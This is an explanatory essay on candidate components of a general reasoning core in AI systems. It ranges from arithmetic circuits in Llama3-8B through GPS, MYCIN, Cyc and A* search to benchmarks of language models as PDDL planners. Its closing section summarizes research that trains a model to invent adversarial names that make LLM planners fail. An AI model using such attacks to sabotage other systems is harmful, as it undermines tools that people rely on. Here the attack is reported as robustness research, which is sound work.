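# Candidate contents of a general reasoning core in AI systems

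## What a general reasoning core would be

A general reasoning core is a proposed set of procedures that an AI system reuses across many subjects and that accounts for much of its ability in each. The proposal is one answer to the question of how much of a system's ability in, for example, chemistry, contract law and programming comes from shared procedures and how much comes from separate knowledge of each subject.

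Good performance alone does not establish that a model has a general reasoning core. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes general-purpose models designing new proteins by reasoning and writing code, with specialized biology models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. GPT-6 could have achieved this by applying a general way of solving problems to what it had read about proteins, but it could also have learned so much protein chemistry in training that it needed little else.

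### The systems in question

The dispute is mostly about neural networks. A neural network passes data through layers of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections of differing strength. Those strengths are the network's weights, and training adjusts them over many examples so that the network makes fewer mistakes. Nobody writes the resulting procedure by hand, so people have to study the network to find out what the procedure is. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most for interpreting the rest. A language model is a neural network, usually a transformer, trained to predict text.

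Developers then often train the model further by reinforcement learning, rewarding the outputs they want and penalizing the ones they don't. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer and assign the reward. A reasoning model is a language model that has had a lot of this training and works through a problem at length before answering. The steps it writes out are its chain of thought. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, letting models generate such steps brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

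A trained model can also adapt to a new task from material in the prompt, with no change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, if you tell a language model that the made-up word "vulpnftj" equals −1 and ask for 3 plus vulpnftj, it answers 2, though the word almost certainly never served as a variable in its training data. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* gives this example but treats it as not very impressive, arguing that the model already had a slot for "name of a variable" and simply filled it. Much of the disagreement is about whether filling such slots at higher and higher levels of abstraction would add up to general reasoning.

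### What "compact" means

People who believe in a core usually describe it as compact, which can mean several things. A procedure may be short enough to write out in a few lines. It may be non-composite, meaning one method rather than a collection of specialized ones. Or it may take up only a small share of a model's weights. These properties are easy to confuse, and arithmetic shows why that is a mistake.

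Column addition, as children learn it at school, is a single short method: add the digits from the right, carry, and repeat. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for something like it inside Llama3-8B, an open language model from Meta, as it completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =" with no written working. They ran the model on one problem, replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity from another problem, and measured how much the answer shifted. The components that mattered accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance on problems it could solve. In the middle and late layers, where the answer forms, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5 percent, were enough.

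Llama3-8B does arithmetic with a small part of the model, but its method is nothing like the column addition taught in school. One neuron raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction falls in that range. Others respond to a range of operands, or to a pattern of remainders. The correct answer gets the highest score because many such rules each raise it a little. The researchers could sort 91 percent of the most important neurons into types like these, and about 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation served only that operation. Because the method consists of so many separate rules, it would take far longer to write out than column addition.

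Newer models do something similar on a related task. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. The short rule is to convert both to one unit and compare. If the models did only that, the true difference between the quantities should predict their preferences even when the two are close. But for close pairs of metric lengths in one Qwen model, the true difference explained about 2 percent of the variation in preference, while two crude cues (which number is bigger and which unit is bigger) explained 76 percent.

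Other researchers have found tidier methods. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier work on arithmetic into two camps. The evidence from the camp that favors tidier methods includes a proposed "clock" method, which adds numbers using trigonometry, and components in larger models that specialize in carrying. Whichever camp is right about addition, the size of part of a network doesn't indicate whether it contains one method or hundreds.

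### The case for a core

The best-known argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. Humans share about 95 percent of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only about three times as large, yet humans can learn an enormous variety of subjects that chimpanzees can't. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams by instinct. A person can look at both and think of a huge dam with honeycomb bracing inside. Nothing in human evolution selected for rocketry or special relativity, so evolution can hardly have supplied separate machinery for each. Yudkowsky concludes that the gains came from something shared, some set of improvements that helps with subproblems found in a great many subjects at once. (He is comparing species. The g factor, which psychologists infer from differences between people's test scores, is a separate matter.)

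Yudkowsky calls these shared subproblems deep commonalities across cognitive domains, and he thinks intuition underrates them. An ancient Greek would have seen captaining a ship, forging iron and fighting with a spear as unrelated skills. Someone who knew about the cerebellum might notice that all three involve controlling movement in real time and correcting errors along the way. Yudkowsky admits that the example is much too simple, but he uses it to show why intuition errs in this direction. The differences between a ship and an anvil are obvious, while seeing what the two trades have in common takes a theory of the brain.

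In Yudkowsky's view, whether one ability brings another with it depends on how much of the underlying work the two share. His extreme case is a hypothetical system that can drive blue cars but not red ones. Driving is the same work for both, so engineers would have to add something to stop the system from driving red cars. At the other extreme, a program can play tic-tac-toe perfectly and do nothing else, and the same turned out to be true of superhuman Go, contrary to some serious predictions. Most of the pairs worth arguing about, such as engineering and human psychology, lie somewhere between these extremes.

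The chimpanzee comparison makes shared machinery likely, but it is much weaker evidence that the machinery is short or that it is one thing. Yudkowsky's statement of the hypothesis allows for an unknown number of new algorithms and better versions of old ones, along with bigger brains and other resources. The small genetic difference also limits only what evolution could add to the newborn brain, and an adult's ability may consist largely of what develops afterward. Culture may explain most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, an objection that Nate Soares (2022) mentions in *A central AI alignment problem* but declines to argue through.

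*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* presents a stronger version of this idea. It describes general intelligence as a "heuristics generator", a component that quickly finds guidelines for doing well in an unfamiliar environment without much trial and error. On this view, a system either has this component or lacks it, just as a computing system either is or isn't universal. One commenter replied that people had once thought logic, mathematics, planning, strategy games, language and art all required some core of generality, but engineers had built systems that did each of them without one. That track record is weaker evidence against such a core now that a single network does most of these things. If the abilities still depend on separate mechanisms, researchers have to find those mechanisms within one set of weights.

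### The case for an ensemble

*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, carefully states the opposing view. Its compact hypothesis is that some non-composite methods work efficiently on real-world problems. Its ensemble hypothesis is that any non-composite method is either hopelessly slow or not really universal, and that a general mind works by combining many narrow problem solvers. The post mostly uses "compact" to mean non-composite, so even AIXI, a theoretical agent with a very short definition, doesn't qualify. If the compact hypothesis is right, getting better at prediction in one domain should reliably help in others, whereas if the ensemble hypothesis is right, predicting well in a new domain requires learning that domain.

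The author leans toward the ensemble, mainly because of evidence from face recognition. People with damage to one region of the visual cortex can lose the ability to tell faces apart while still recognizing objects, and a much rarer condition has the reverse effect. So the machinery for objects cannot stand in for the machinery for faces. Face recognition also narrows during infancy. At six months, babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human ones. In studies of white infants, three-month-olds recognized familiar faces from four racial groups, while nine-month-olds recognized only those from their own. The author argues that a general face recognizer would not narrow like this.

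The same post also includes evidence on the other side. In people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille, and experiments on infant animals suggest that a region becomes visual because it receives input from the optic nerve. Cortex that adapts to whatever input it receives looks a lot like general learning machinery. Perceptual narrowing fits that reading too, since a general learner that sees mostly one kind of face should come to specialize in that kind. The face evidence is therefore good evidence about what learning produces, but it doesn't establish how general the learning is.

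AI models offer a loose parallel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes their abilities as "jagged" and lists counting objects in an image and reasoning about physical space among their weaknesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, includes a breakdown of 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models. Of these failures, 53 percent were mistakes about what the picture plainly shows, 41 percent were failures to infer what it leaves implicit, and only 5 percent were errors in abstract reasoning. Learning to reason has not automatically made models good at seeing, which favors the ensemble view. But someone can believe in a core without expecting it to provide visual ability, so the result is better evidence about how little a core could do unaided than about whether one exists.

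The author's other argument is mathematical. The no-free-lunch theorems show that every search method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so one method can outperform another only by exploiting some regularity in the problems. The author accepts the usual reply that real problems are full of regularities, but questions how regular they are. If human intelligence is an ensemble, the world may not be regular enough for anything simpler to work well.

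This step is shaky. As a commenter pointed out, a problem can have plenty of structure to exploit and still need piecemeal treatment. On a flat plain with a hundred tall spikes, for example, each spike has to be found separately. The author also concedes that evolution may have started with an ensemble and had no route from there to anything neater.

### A procedure that builds other procedures

If a mind has specialized circuits for chess and typing, and one general procedure built both as they were needed, it is unclear whether to call that mind a core or an ensemble. People are roughly like this, according to the LessWrong post. They get good at chess or the piano by growing dedicated circuits, and whatever general machinery they have mostly serves to build those circuits.

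A commenter objected that a two-way split hides this case. Unlike a mind with a fixed stock of skills, a mind that can build new ones isn't stuck when a problem falls outside its current skills. The commenter suggested that, for many purposes, this difference matters more than whether the skills are specialized. The author answered that the ensemble hypothesis had always meant minds that can build new skills, and that being better at building them mostly means learning the next domain faster. It does not raise accuracy across the domains a system already knows.

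This is similar to the "heuristics generator", which is also a general procedure that produces specialized ones. At this point, believers and skeptics disagree mainly about how fast the builder works and how much data each new skill still needs from its own domain, both of which are measurable.

### Why the contents matter for AI risk

The contents of the core affect which abilities would arrive together. Soares argues that many different kinds of training teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and that a simple logical structure underlies those lessons. He therefore expects capabilities to spread, at some point sharply, into domains far from anything in training. He does not expect alignment (a system's pursuing what its developers intend) to spread with them, because no comparable structure pulls a system's goals toward the intended ones. He draws an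 analogy to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, although humans went on to invent condoms. Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, contrasts this with the opposite claim from Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope, who argue that people find it easier to know what they want than how to get it, so a system could absorb human preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes attributes part of the disagreement to different expectations about how much AI systems will keep learning without human supervision. Soares's worry also depends on what is shared across domains, since the spread of a common procedure for catching errors would differ from the spread of a common procedure for making plans. If abilities are mostly an ensemble, they should arrive more nearly one domain at a time.

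### The candidates

Researchers have put forward these procedures as possible contents of a core:

- planning and search, or looking ahead through possible actions for ones that reach a goal
- world modeling, or predicting how an environment will change, including in response to actions
- universal induction, which weighs every explanation that fits the data and favors the simpler ones
- composition, the combining of known parts in new ways
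- analogy, which carries relations over from a familiar case to an unfamiliar one
- abstraction formation, the making of new concepts that cover many particular cases
- step-by-step computation, in which each written result feeds the next step
- self-correction, or noticing and repairing one's own errors
- learning how to learn, or getting better at picking up new tasks

The three questions that matter for each candidate are how short the procedure is, whether it works unchanged in a new domain, and what the domain must supply.

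A candidate for a general reasoning core can be short and general yet contribute little to solving problems. Random search, which tries answers until one passes, can be described in one sentence and works unchanged on any problem with a finite number of possible answers, provided the domain supplies a test for a right one. But it is useless for almost all problems, because the number of possible answers is usually far too large to search. Something has to reduce that number, whether facts, rules of thumb or a better way of representing the problem, and a candidate that looks short and general may owe most of its success to that addition.

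## The General Problem Solver and the case for knowledge

Researchers tried to write down a general reasoning core decades before language models existed. The best-known attempt is the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which *Report on a general problem-solving program* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1959) presented as one method for many kinds of problem. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had already built a program that could only prove theorems in logic. According to *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992), Newell later described GPS as the first program with pretensions to generality, because it kept the machinery for solving problems separate from the description of any particular task. That separation makes it possible to see how much the machinery and the task description each contributed.

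### Means-ends analysis

GPS worked by means-ends analysis. A problem consists of a present state, a goal state and some operators, which are actions that turn one state into another. GPS compares the present state with the goal, picks the most important difference and looks in a table for an operator that reduces differences of that kind. If the operator's conditions hold, GPS applies it and compares again. If they don't, meeting them becomes a subgoal, which GPS works on in the same way. For example, a traveler in Pittsburgh who wants to be in California picks a flight because it reduces the distance. Boarding requires having a ticket and being at the airport, so these become subgoals.

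A puzzle about a monkey shows the whole process. Rapaport (2001), in *G.P.S. (continued)*, reproduces a specification of it from a 1971 textbook. The monkey is at place 1, a box is at place 2, and some bananas hang out of reach over a third spot. The monkey can walk, push the box (if it is standing at the box), climb onto the box (likewise), or grab the bananas (if the box is under them and the monkey is on the box). Worked by hand, the solution goes like this:

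1. The monkey's hand is empty and should hold the bananas. Only grabbing changes what is in the hand, but neither of its conditions holds: the box is in the wrong place and the monkey isn't on it.
2. The specification ranks the box's position as harder to fix than the monkey's, so GPS deals with the box first. Pushing would move it, but the monkey isn't at the box.
3. The monkey walks to place 2, which makes pushing possible, and pushes the box under the bananas.
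4. The monkey still isn't on the box, so it climbs up.
5. Both conditions for grabbing now hold, and the monkey takes the bananas.

People supplied nearly everything specific in that solution. They decided that a state consists of three facts (where the monkey is, where the box is and what the hand holds), wrote out the operators with their conditions, and ranked the differences. The ranking matters because if GPS had dealt with the monkey's position first, the monkey would have climbed the box at place 2 and then had to get down again to push it. The table linking differences to operators doesn't help, since it marks every operator as worth trying for every difference.

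In logic the table is more useful. Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, traces a run in which GPS turns "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". The program detects that R is on the wrong side of the "and", and the table gives a rule for swapping sides. It then detects an "if... then" where there should be an "or", and the table gives a rule for rewriting one as the other. A last swap puts P and Q in the right order. The run takes three rule applications and ten goals. A longer trace of the same problem, in *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, includes a false start. GPS evaluates a different rule for removing the "if... then", but rejects it because making the expression fit the rule would be no easier than removing the original difference.

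Newell's guide also puts the size of the core at about 4,700 words of computer memory. The material for logic added 2,100 words, and the material for Missionaries and Cannibals, a river-crossing puzzle, added 900. (The underlying programming language took another 7,000.) So the GPS core was short, worked unchanged on both tasks, and was bigger than what either task added to it. For tasks like these, where about two thousand words of memory or fewer can hold everything the program needs to be told about the subject, the core looks like the main part of the system.

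### Why GPS did not scale

George Ernst and Newell tested the program's generality in their 1969 book *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*. They ran a later version on eleven kinds of task, including simple integrals, the Tower of Hanoi, water-jug puzzles, parsing sentences and continuing a series of letters. GPS solved examples of ten of them. The eleventh, crossing each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once, is impossible. These results are evidence that means-ends analysis is domain-independent, but the examples were small, and much of the effort went into finding ways to describe each new task in a form the core could use.

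The program couldn't solve bigger problems, partly because the number of possible operator sequences grows so quickly with their length. If ten operators apply at every step, there are a thousand possible sequences of three steps and ten billion of ten steps. Means-ends analysis cuts this number by ignoring operators that don't reduce the current difference, but this works only if reducing differences means getting closer to the goal, which it often doesn't. *Problems with GPS*, a set of university course notes, points out that knowing you want to checkmate your opponent is very little help in deciding how to open a chess game. The notes also mention that achieving one subgoal could undo another, which could make the program loop, and that storing a complete description of the world at every step used up memory.

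A programmer had to formulate the problem before GPS could start. Laird and Rosenbloom list this as one weakness among several, but it seems to me the deeper limitation.

Much of the skill in solving a problem is knowing which actions and facts about the situation to consider. In the monkey puzzle, someone had already left out the color of the box and the time of day.

### Expert systems

Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, and his colleagues at Stanford built DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of a molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments it breaks into. DENDRAL still searched through candidate structures, but it kept the search small by using chemists' rules to discard most of them. In a 1977 paper, *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum argued that such a program gets its power from its knowledge and that its method of inference matters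 much less, which was the opposite of the lesson GPS had encouraged. Programs of this kind became known as expert systems.

The format for the knowledge came from Newell. He and Simon had been studying how people solve puzzles and were frustrated that GPS could get stuck, so they had turned to storing knowledge as separate if-then rules, each of which applies whenever its conditions hold. Laird and Rosenbloom report that Feigenbaum and his colleague Bruce Buchanan heard Newell lecture on these rules in 1967 and adopted them for DENDRAL.

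MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, used roughly 500 such rules to recommend antibiotics. Under one of them, a bacterium that stains a certain way, is round and grows in chains is probably a streptococcus. MYCIN reasoned backward. To identify a patient's organism, it looked for rules that would identify one, then for further rules that would settle whether their conditions held, and asked the doctor when it ran out of rules. This procedure is as short as GPS's and sets subgoals in much the same way.

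An early evaluation of MYCIN on blood infections gave encouraging results, but they were hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the computer and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment (*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, 1979). Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore ran a blinded test, reported in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979). Eight experts on meningitis judged treatments for ten cases without knowing who had chosen them. The treatments came from MYCIN and nine human prescribers, including five specialists on the Stanford faculty. The experts found MYCIN's treatment acceptable 65 percent of the time, against 42.5 to 62.5 percent for the five specialists. Each prescriber received 80 verdicts, so MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was two verdicts. The test is good evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists on these cases, but not that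 it beat them.

William van Melle, a student on the project, then removed the medical rules. The remaining program, EMYCIN (for "essential MYCIN"), could reason backward through rules on any subject once someone supplied them. Other teams added their own. PUFF used EMYCIN to interpret lung function tests, and SACON used it to advise engineers on analyzing the strength of structures. The same engine therefore worked in both medicine and engineering, and the difference in the two programs' expertise came entirely from their rules.

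EMYCIN shows that the work of building a system for a new subject was mainly in acquiring the rules. A team could reuse the engine, but had to extract the rules from experts one at a time. The engine was useless without rules, but this doesn't prove that it was unimportant, since the rules would have been equally useless without an engine. The engine also wasn't fully general. It suited tasks that go from evidence to a diagnosis or recommendation, but worked poorly for designing something or planning a long series of actions.

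Newell didn't think knowledge had replaced search. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), where he warns readers that he is a partisan, he observes that expert systems kept using heuristic search, and that those without it worked on problems that were very easy relative to the amount of knowledge in the program. He also distinguishes searching through possible solutions from searching memory for knowledge that can guide the first search. He argues that an intelligent system needs both, and that the memory search can be fast because the memory is organized for it in advance. This is a reasonable defense of a reasoning core, though such a core would need a well-stocked memory.

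### Cyc

Expert systems failed badly outside their specialties. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist who had worked with Feigenbaum, liked to describe a skin-disease program that diagnosed measles when given a description of a rusty car. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, first published in 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that people avoid such mistakes by falling back on general knowledge, or on comparisons with distant subjects, when their specialized knowledge runs out, and that a program would need millions of ordinary facts to do the same. They planned to have people enter these facts by hand until the program knew enough to learn the rest by reading, which they hoped would happen in the mid-1990s.

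Lenat had started the project, called Cyc, in 1984, and he worked on it until his death in 2023. By 2017 it held more than 24 million rules and assertions, the product of over a thousand person-years of work. Cyc found some commercial uses, but it never became able to take over the work of adding to its knowledge. It came to use more than a thousand specialized reasoners, each quick at one kind of inference, because general theorem proving was far too slow on a knowledge base that size, according to a 2023 paper by Lenat and Gary Marcus comparing Cyc with language models. That favors the ensemble view, at least for reasoning in formal logic. Cyc is also strong evidence against entering knowledge by hand. It is weaker evidence against Lenat and Feigenbaum's estimate of how much knowledge a program needs, since a thousand person-years may have been too few.

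### Content, architecture and the bitter lesson

Cyc became a point of dispute in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI might advance. In a post called *I Heart CYC*, Hanson agreed with Lenat that researchers overrate architecture (the design of the reasoning system) and that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. If he was right, a new design was unlikely to produce a sudden leap, because any system would still have to accumulate knowledge. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge into whatever design they used, since nothing else matched its size and scope.

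Yudkowsky had already answered this kind of view in *Artificial Addition* (2007). He imagines engineers who don't understand addition and try to build a calculator by entering sums, such as "seven plus six is thirteen", as separate facts. They never have enough facts, and some of them conclude that they need a bigger database, when they actually need the procedure that generates all the sums. The parable is persuasive about addition, where a short procedure exists, but whether one exists for common sense is disputed. Llama3-8B does arithmetic with many separate rules for ranges and remainders, which shows that a network can manage with piecemeal methods even where a short procedure is available.

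Neither man was entirely right. Language models needed an enormous amount of content, as Hanson would have expected, but their developers got it from raw text and made little use of Cyc. Learning from raw text also required advances in learning methods and network design, which mattered more than Hanson's emphasis on content would suggest.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues for general methods in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He says researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into their programs, made quick progress, and then lost to people who used simpler methods with more computing power. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep using more computation. His argument seems at first to refute Feigenbaum directly.

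For learning, it mostly shifts the gathering of knowledge from researchers to the general method. Sutton says that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and concludes that researchers should build in only the methods that can find and capture that complexity. A trained network still holds a vast amount of domain-specific structure, and a language model with its training removed would be about as useful as EMYCIN without rules. So Sutton refutes the case for writing knowledge by hand, and he also makes it hard to maintain that the general method matters little, since it now gathers the knowledge. He does not refute Feigenbaum's claim that competence depends on a great deal of specific knowledge.

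Search is a more serious problem for Feigenbaum, because it can sometimes replace knowledge. Newell notes that by 1975, when much of the field had turned to knowledge, successful chess programs were examining a million positions per move. This works in chess because the rules are exact and a program can work out the result of any move for itself. A program choosing an antibiotic can't work out by search alone which drugs kill which bacteria, so it has to get that knowledge from somewhere else.

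## Planning and search

Researchers have defined planning more exactly than any other candidate. A planning problem has the same parts as the problems GPS worked on: an initial state, a goal and a set of actions, each with its own preconditions. A state is a list of facts, such as "the truck is in Paris" and "the package is in the truck", and an action's effects are the facts it makes true or false. Driving the truck from Paris to London requires "the truck is in Paris" to be true, then makes it false and makes "the truck is in London" true. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal holds.

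Researchers usually write these problems in a formal language called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). One file describes the actions available in a domain, such as package delivery, and another gives the objects, initial state and goal of one particular problem. A program called a planner reads both files and looks for a plan. Like GPS with its means-ends analysis, the planner has no built-in knowledge of any particular domain.

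### Best-first search

Most leading planners use some form of best-first search, which *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) describes as a loop of three steps. The planner keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet examined. It takes the most promising state off the list and works out every state that a single action can produce from it. If none of these satisfies the goal, it adds the new ones to the list and repeats the loop.

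Nearly everything depends on how the planner decides which state is most promising. The A* algorithm, which dates from 1968, gives each state n a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

A* always examines the state n with the lowest f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the cost of getting from the start to n and h(n) is a heuristic estimate of the cost of getting from n to the goal. If h never overestimates, A* returns a plan with the lowest possible cost.

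Suppose a truck on an endless grid of streets has to reach an intersection four blocks east, and each action drives it one block. With no heuristic, h is zero everywhere and the search examines the intersections nearest the start first. It examines all 25 intersections within three blocks of the start (counting the start itself) before any of the 16 that are four blocks away. It therefore examines between 26 and 41 intersections, depending on the order in which it examines those 16.

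Now let h be the number of blocks left to the destination. The start has f = 0 + 4 = 4, and the next intersection east has f = 1 + 3 = 4. The intersections to the north, south and west each have f = 1 + 5 = 6, so the search skips them and goes straight to the destination, examining five intersections in all. If the destination is ten blocks away, the search examines 11 intersections with the heuristic and at least 182 without it.

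The heuristic doesn't have to be perfect. If roadworks close the last intersection before the destination, h is too low because it ignores the closure. The search follows the road two blocks east, reaches the closure and returns to its list, where the best remaining intersections have f = 6. If it breaks ties in favor of a smaller h, it goes around the closure and examines seven intersections. Without the heuristic, it would examine at least 59.

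### A heuristic for any problem

A person who understood streets had to think of counting the blocks, just as a person had to write GPS's table of differences. But a planner can also derive a heuristic from the description of the actions. The usual method is to ignore everything that actions make false, so that facts accumulate and a truck that drives from Paris to London counts as being in both cities. The planner solves this easier problem and uses the length of the solution as h. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) credits the idea to Drew McDermott in 1996 and to Blai Bonet, Gábor Loerincs and Hector Geffner in 1997.

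If the truck must pick up a package two blocks east of its starting point and deliver it two blocks west of that point, the real plan takes eight actions: two drives east, loading, four drives west and unloading. In the easier problem, the truck still counts as being at its starting point after driving east, so it needs only two drives west and the total is six.

The planner finds the six actions by building layers, a method described in *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2023). The first layer holds the facts that are true now. The planner adds every action whose preconditions those facts satisfy, then every fact that those actions make true, and repeats these steps until it reaches the goal or has nothing new to add. In the example, the delivered package appears after four rounds of actions. Tracing back the actions needed to produce it gives two drives in each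 direction, one loading and one unloading. The planner repeats this process for every state it reaches, and nothing in the method is specific to trucks.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, measured how informative such an estimate is. In three domains, they compared the heuristic's ranking of problems by difficulty with the ranking by length of the shortest plan. The heuristic, which needed no training, reached an average correlation of 0.931, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A neural network they designed for the purpose and trained on other domains reached 0.40. However, the test covered only small problems, which exhaustive search could solve in at most 12 steps.

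In some domains, assuming that actions never make anything false is badly misleading. In the Spanner domain, a worker walks down a one-way corridor collecting spanners, each of which can tighten a single nut, and then tightens several nuts at a gate. Under this assumption a spanner never wears out, so the heuristic gives no credit for picking up more than one, and the worker cannot go back for more after reaching the gate.

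Any heuristic also has limits. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that every method takes exponentially long on some problems of this kind. One reason planning is hard is that a short description can require a very long plan. The Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, for example, takes 1,048,575 moves. Bylander also showed that a computer can quickly decide whether a plan exists when actions have no negative effects. But as *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) points out, finding the shortest such plan is still NP-hard, so planners settle for one that is reasonably short.

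### AlphaZero and MuZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which appeared in 2017, learned how to guide its search. It used the same procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, to play chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. From the current position, the program repeatedly follows a promising line of moves until it reaches a position it hasn't evaluated. A neural network estimates who is winning there and which moves look good, and the program uses the first estimate to update its ratings of the moves that led there. It explores moves with good ratings more often, but still tries some that it has rarely explored. After several hundred rounds, AlphaZero plays the move it has explored most. In training it played against itself, and the network learned to predict both the move the search would choose and the winner of the game.

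AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the leading conventional chess engine, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second, because good evaluation made up for the smaller search. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, on tens of millions of self-play games, and the chess network couldn't play Go. MuZero, from 2019, used the same kind of search but didn't need to be given the rules, because it learned to predict the consequences of its moves. It played dozens of Atari video games as well as chess, shogi and Go, again with separate training for each.

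The search procedure also worked better in some domains than in others. Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, trained an AlphaZero-style system on ten planning domains. It solved 73 percent of the test problems in Spanner and 31 percent in Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, but none in six other domains. When the same network design learned from best-first search instead, it solved every test problem in Spanner and Blocksworld. The researchers say AlphaZero's method might do better with more computing power. Even so, a procedure that works unchanged across board games can be a poor choice for puzzles where the only feedback is reaching the goal.

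### Language models as planners

For several years, studies found that language models could not reliably solve even simple planning problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, show that this is no longer true. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Many are large. The usual Blocksworld test for language models has at most five blocks, while theirs has up to 477, with plans of more than a thousand steps.

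Each model received the two PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and couldn't run code or use other tools. A separate program checked every plan and rejected any that contained an impossible action. The researchers then repeated the test with obfuscated tasks, replacing the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings. Three classical planners, including two winners from the 2023 competition, had 30 minutes per task. The table gives the number of tasks each system solved.

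| System | Original names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The totals combine domains with very different results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 solved all 45 Spanner tasks. LAMA, which relies partly on ignoring the negative effects of actions, solved 15. In Rovers, which involves coordinating several planetary vehicles, LAMA solved 34 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16.

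Obfuscation directly tests whether planning ability is domain-independent, because changing the names doesn't change the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when the names were obfuscated. But its chain of thought shows that it recognized four of the eight domains from their structure alone (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport), though it never identified the other four. It might therefore have relied on what it had read about the domains it recognized.

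When the tasks were obfuscated, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 104 solved tasks to 97 in the four domains it recognized, and from 141 to 134 in the other four. If recognition explained the result, the model should have lost fewer tasks in the domains it recognized, so the equal losses are good evidence that it can plan from formal structure. It wrote considerably more reasoning on the obfuscated tasks and sometimes reached the limit of about 65,000 tokens (short chunks of text).

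The result gives less evidence about how the model plans. The model's written reasoning mixes general problem-solving techniques with domain-specific methods. In Blocksworld, for example, it often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. That method always works and needs no search, but it is useless outside Blocksworld.

Language models also need far more computing resources to plan than classical planners do. The classical planners ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory, and when they solved a task, they usually did so within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialized chips. The researchers report that the language models used orders of magnitude more energy and time, even when they solved as many tasks.

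### Misleading names

Some names can hurt a model's planning more than random strings do. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that make other models fail. They rewarded it when a target model's plan didn't work and for choosing names far in meaning from the originals. The tasks were deliberately easy: going to an object in a grid, fetching a key to unlock a door, and stacking a few blocks. They used a conventional solver to confirm that each renamed problem still had a solution.

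In the worst cases, the optimized names cut success by more than 70 percent. DeepSeek-R1 solved 83 percent of the door tasks with the original names, 73 percent with random English words and 14 percent with the optimized names. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figures were 93, 57 and 16 percent. The attack was weaker elsewhere. When DeepSeek-R1 had to go to an object and could act one step at a time and see the result, it still succeeded 92 percent of the time.

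These results don't conflict with those of Corrêa and colleagues. Obadinma and Zhu tested DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss-120b, which all came out before Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek-R1 is the only model family in both studies, and it was fragile in both. Its score on the larger Blocksworld tasks fell from 19 to 3 under random strings. Neither study tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with names optimized to mislead it, so its small loss with random strings doesn't show that it would cope with them.

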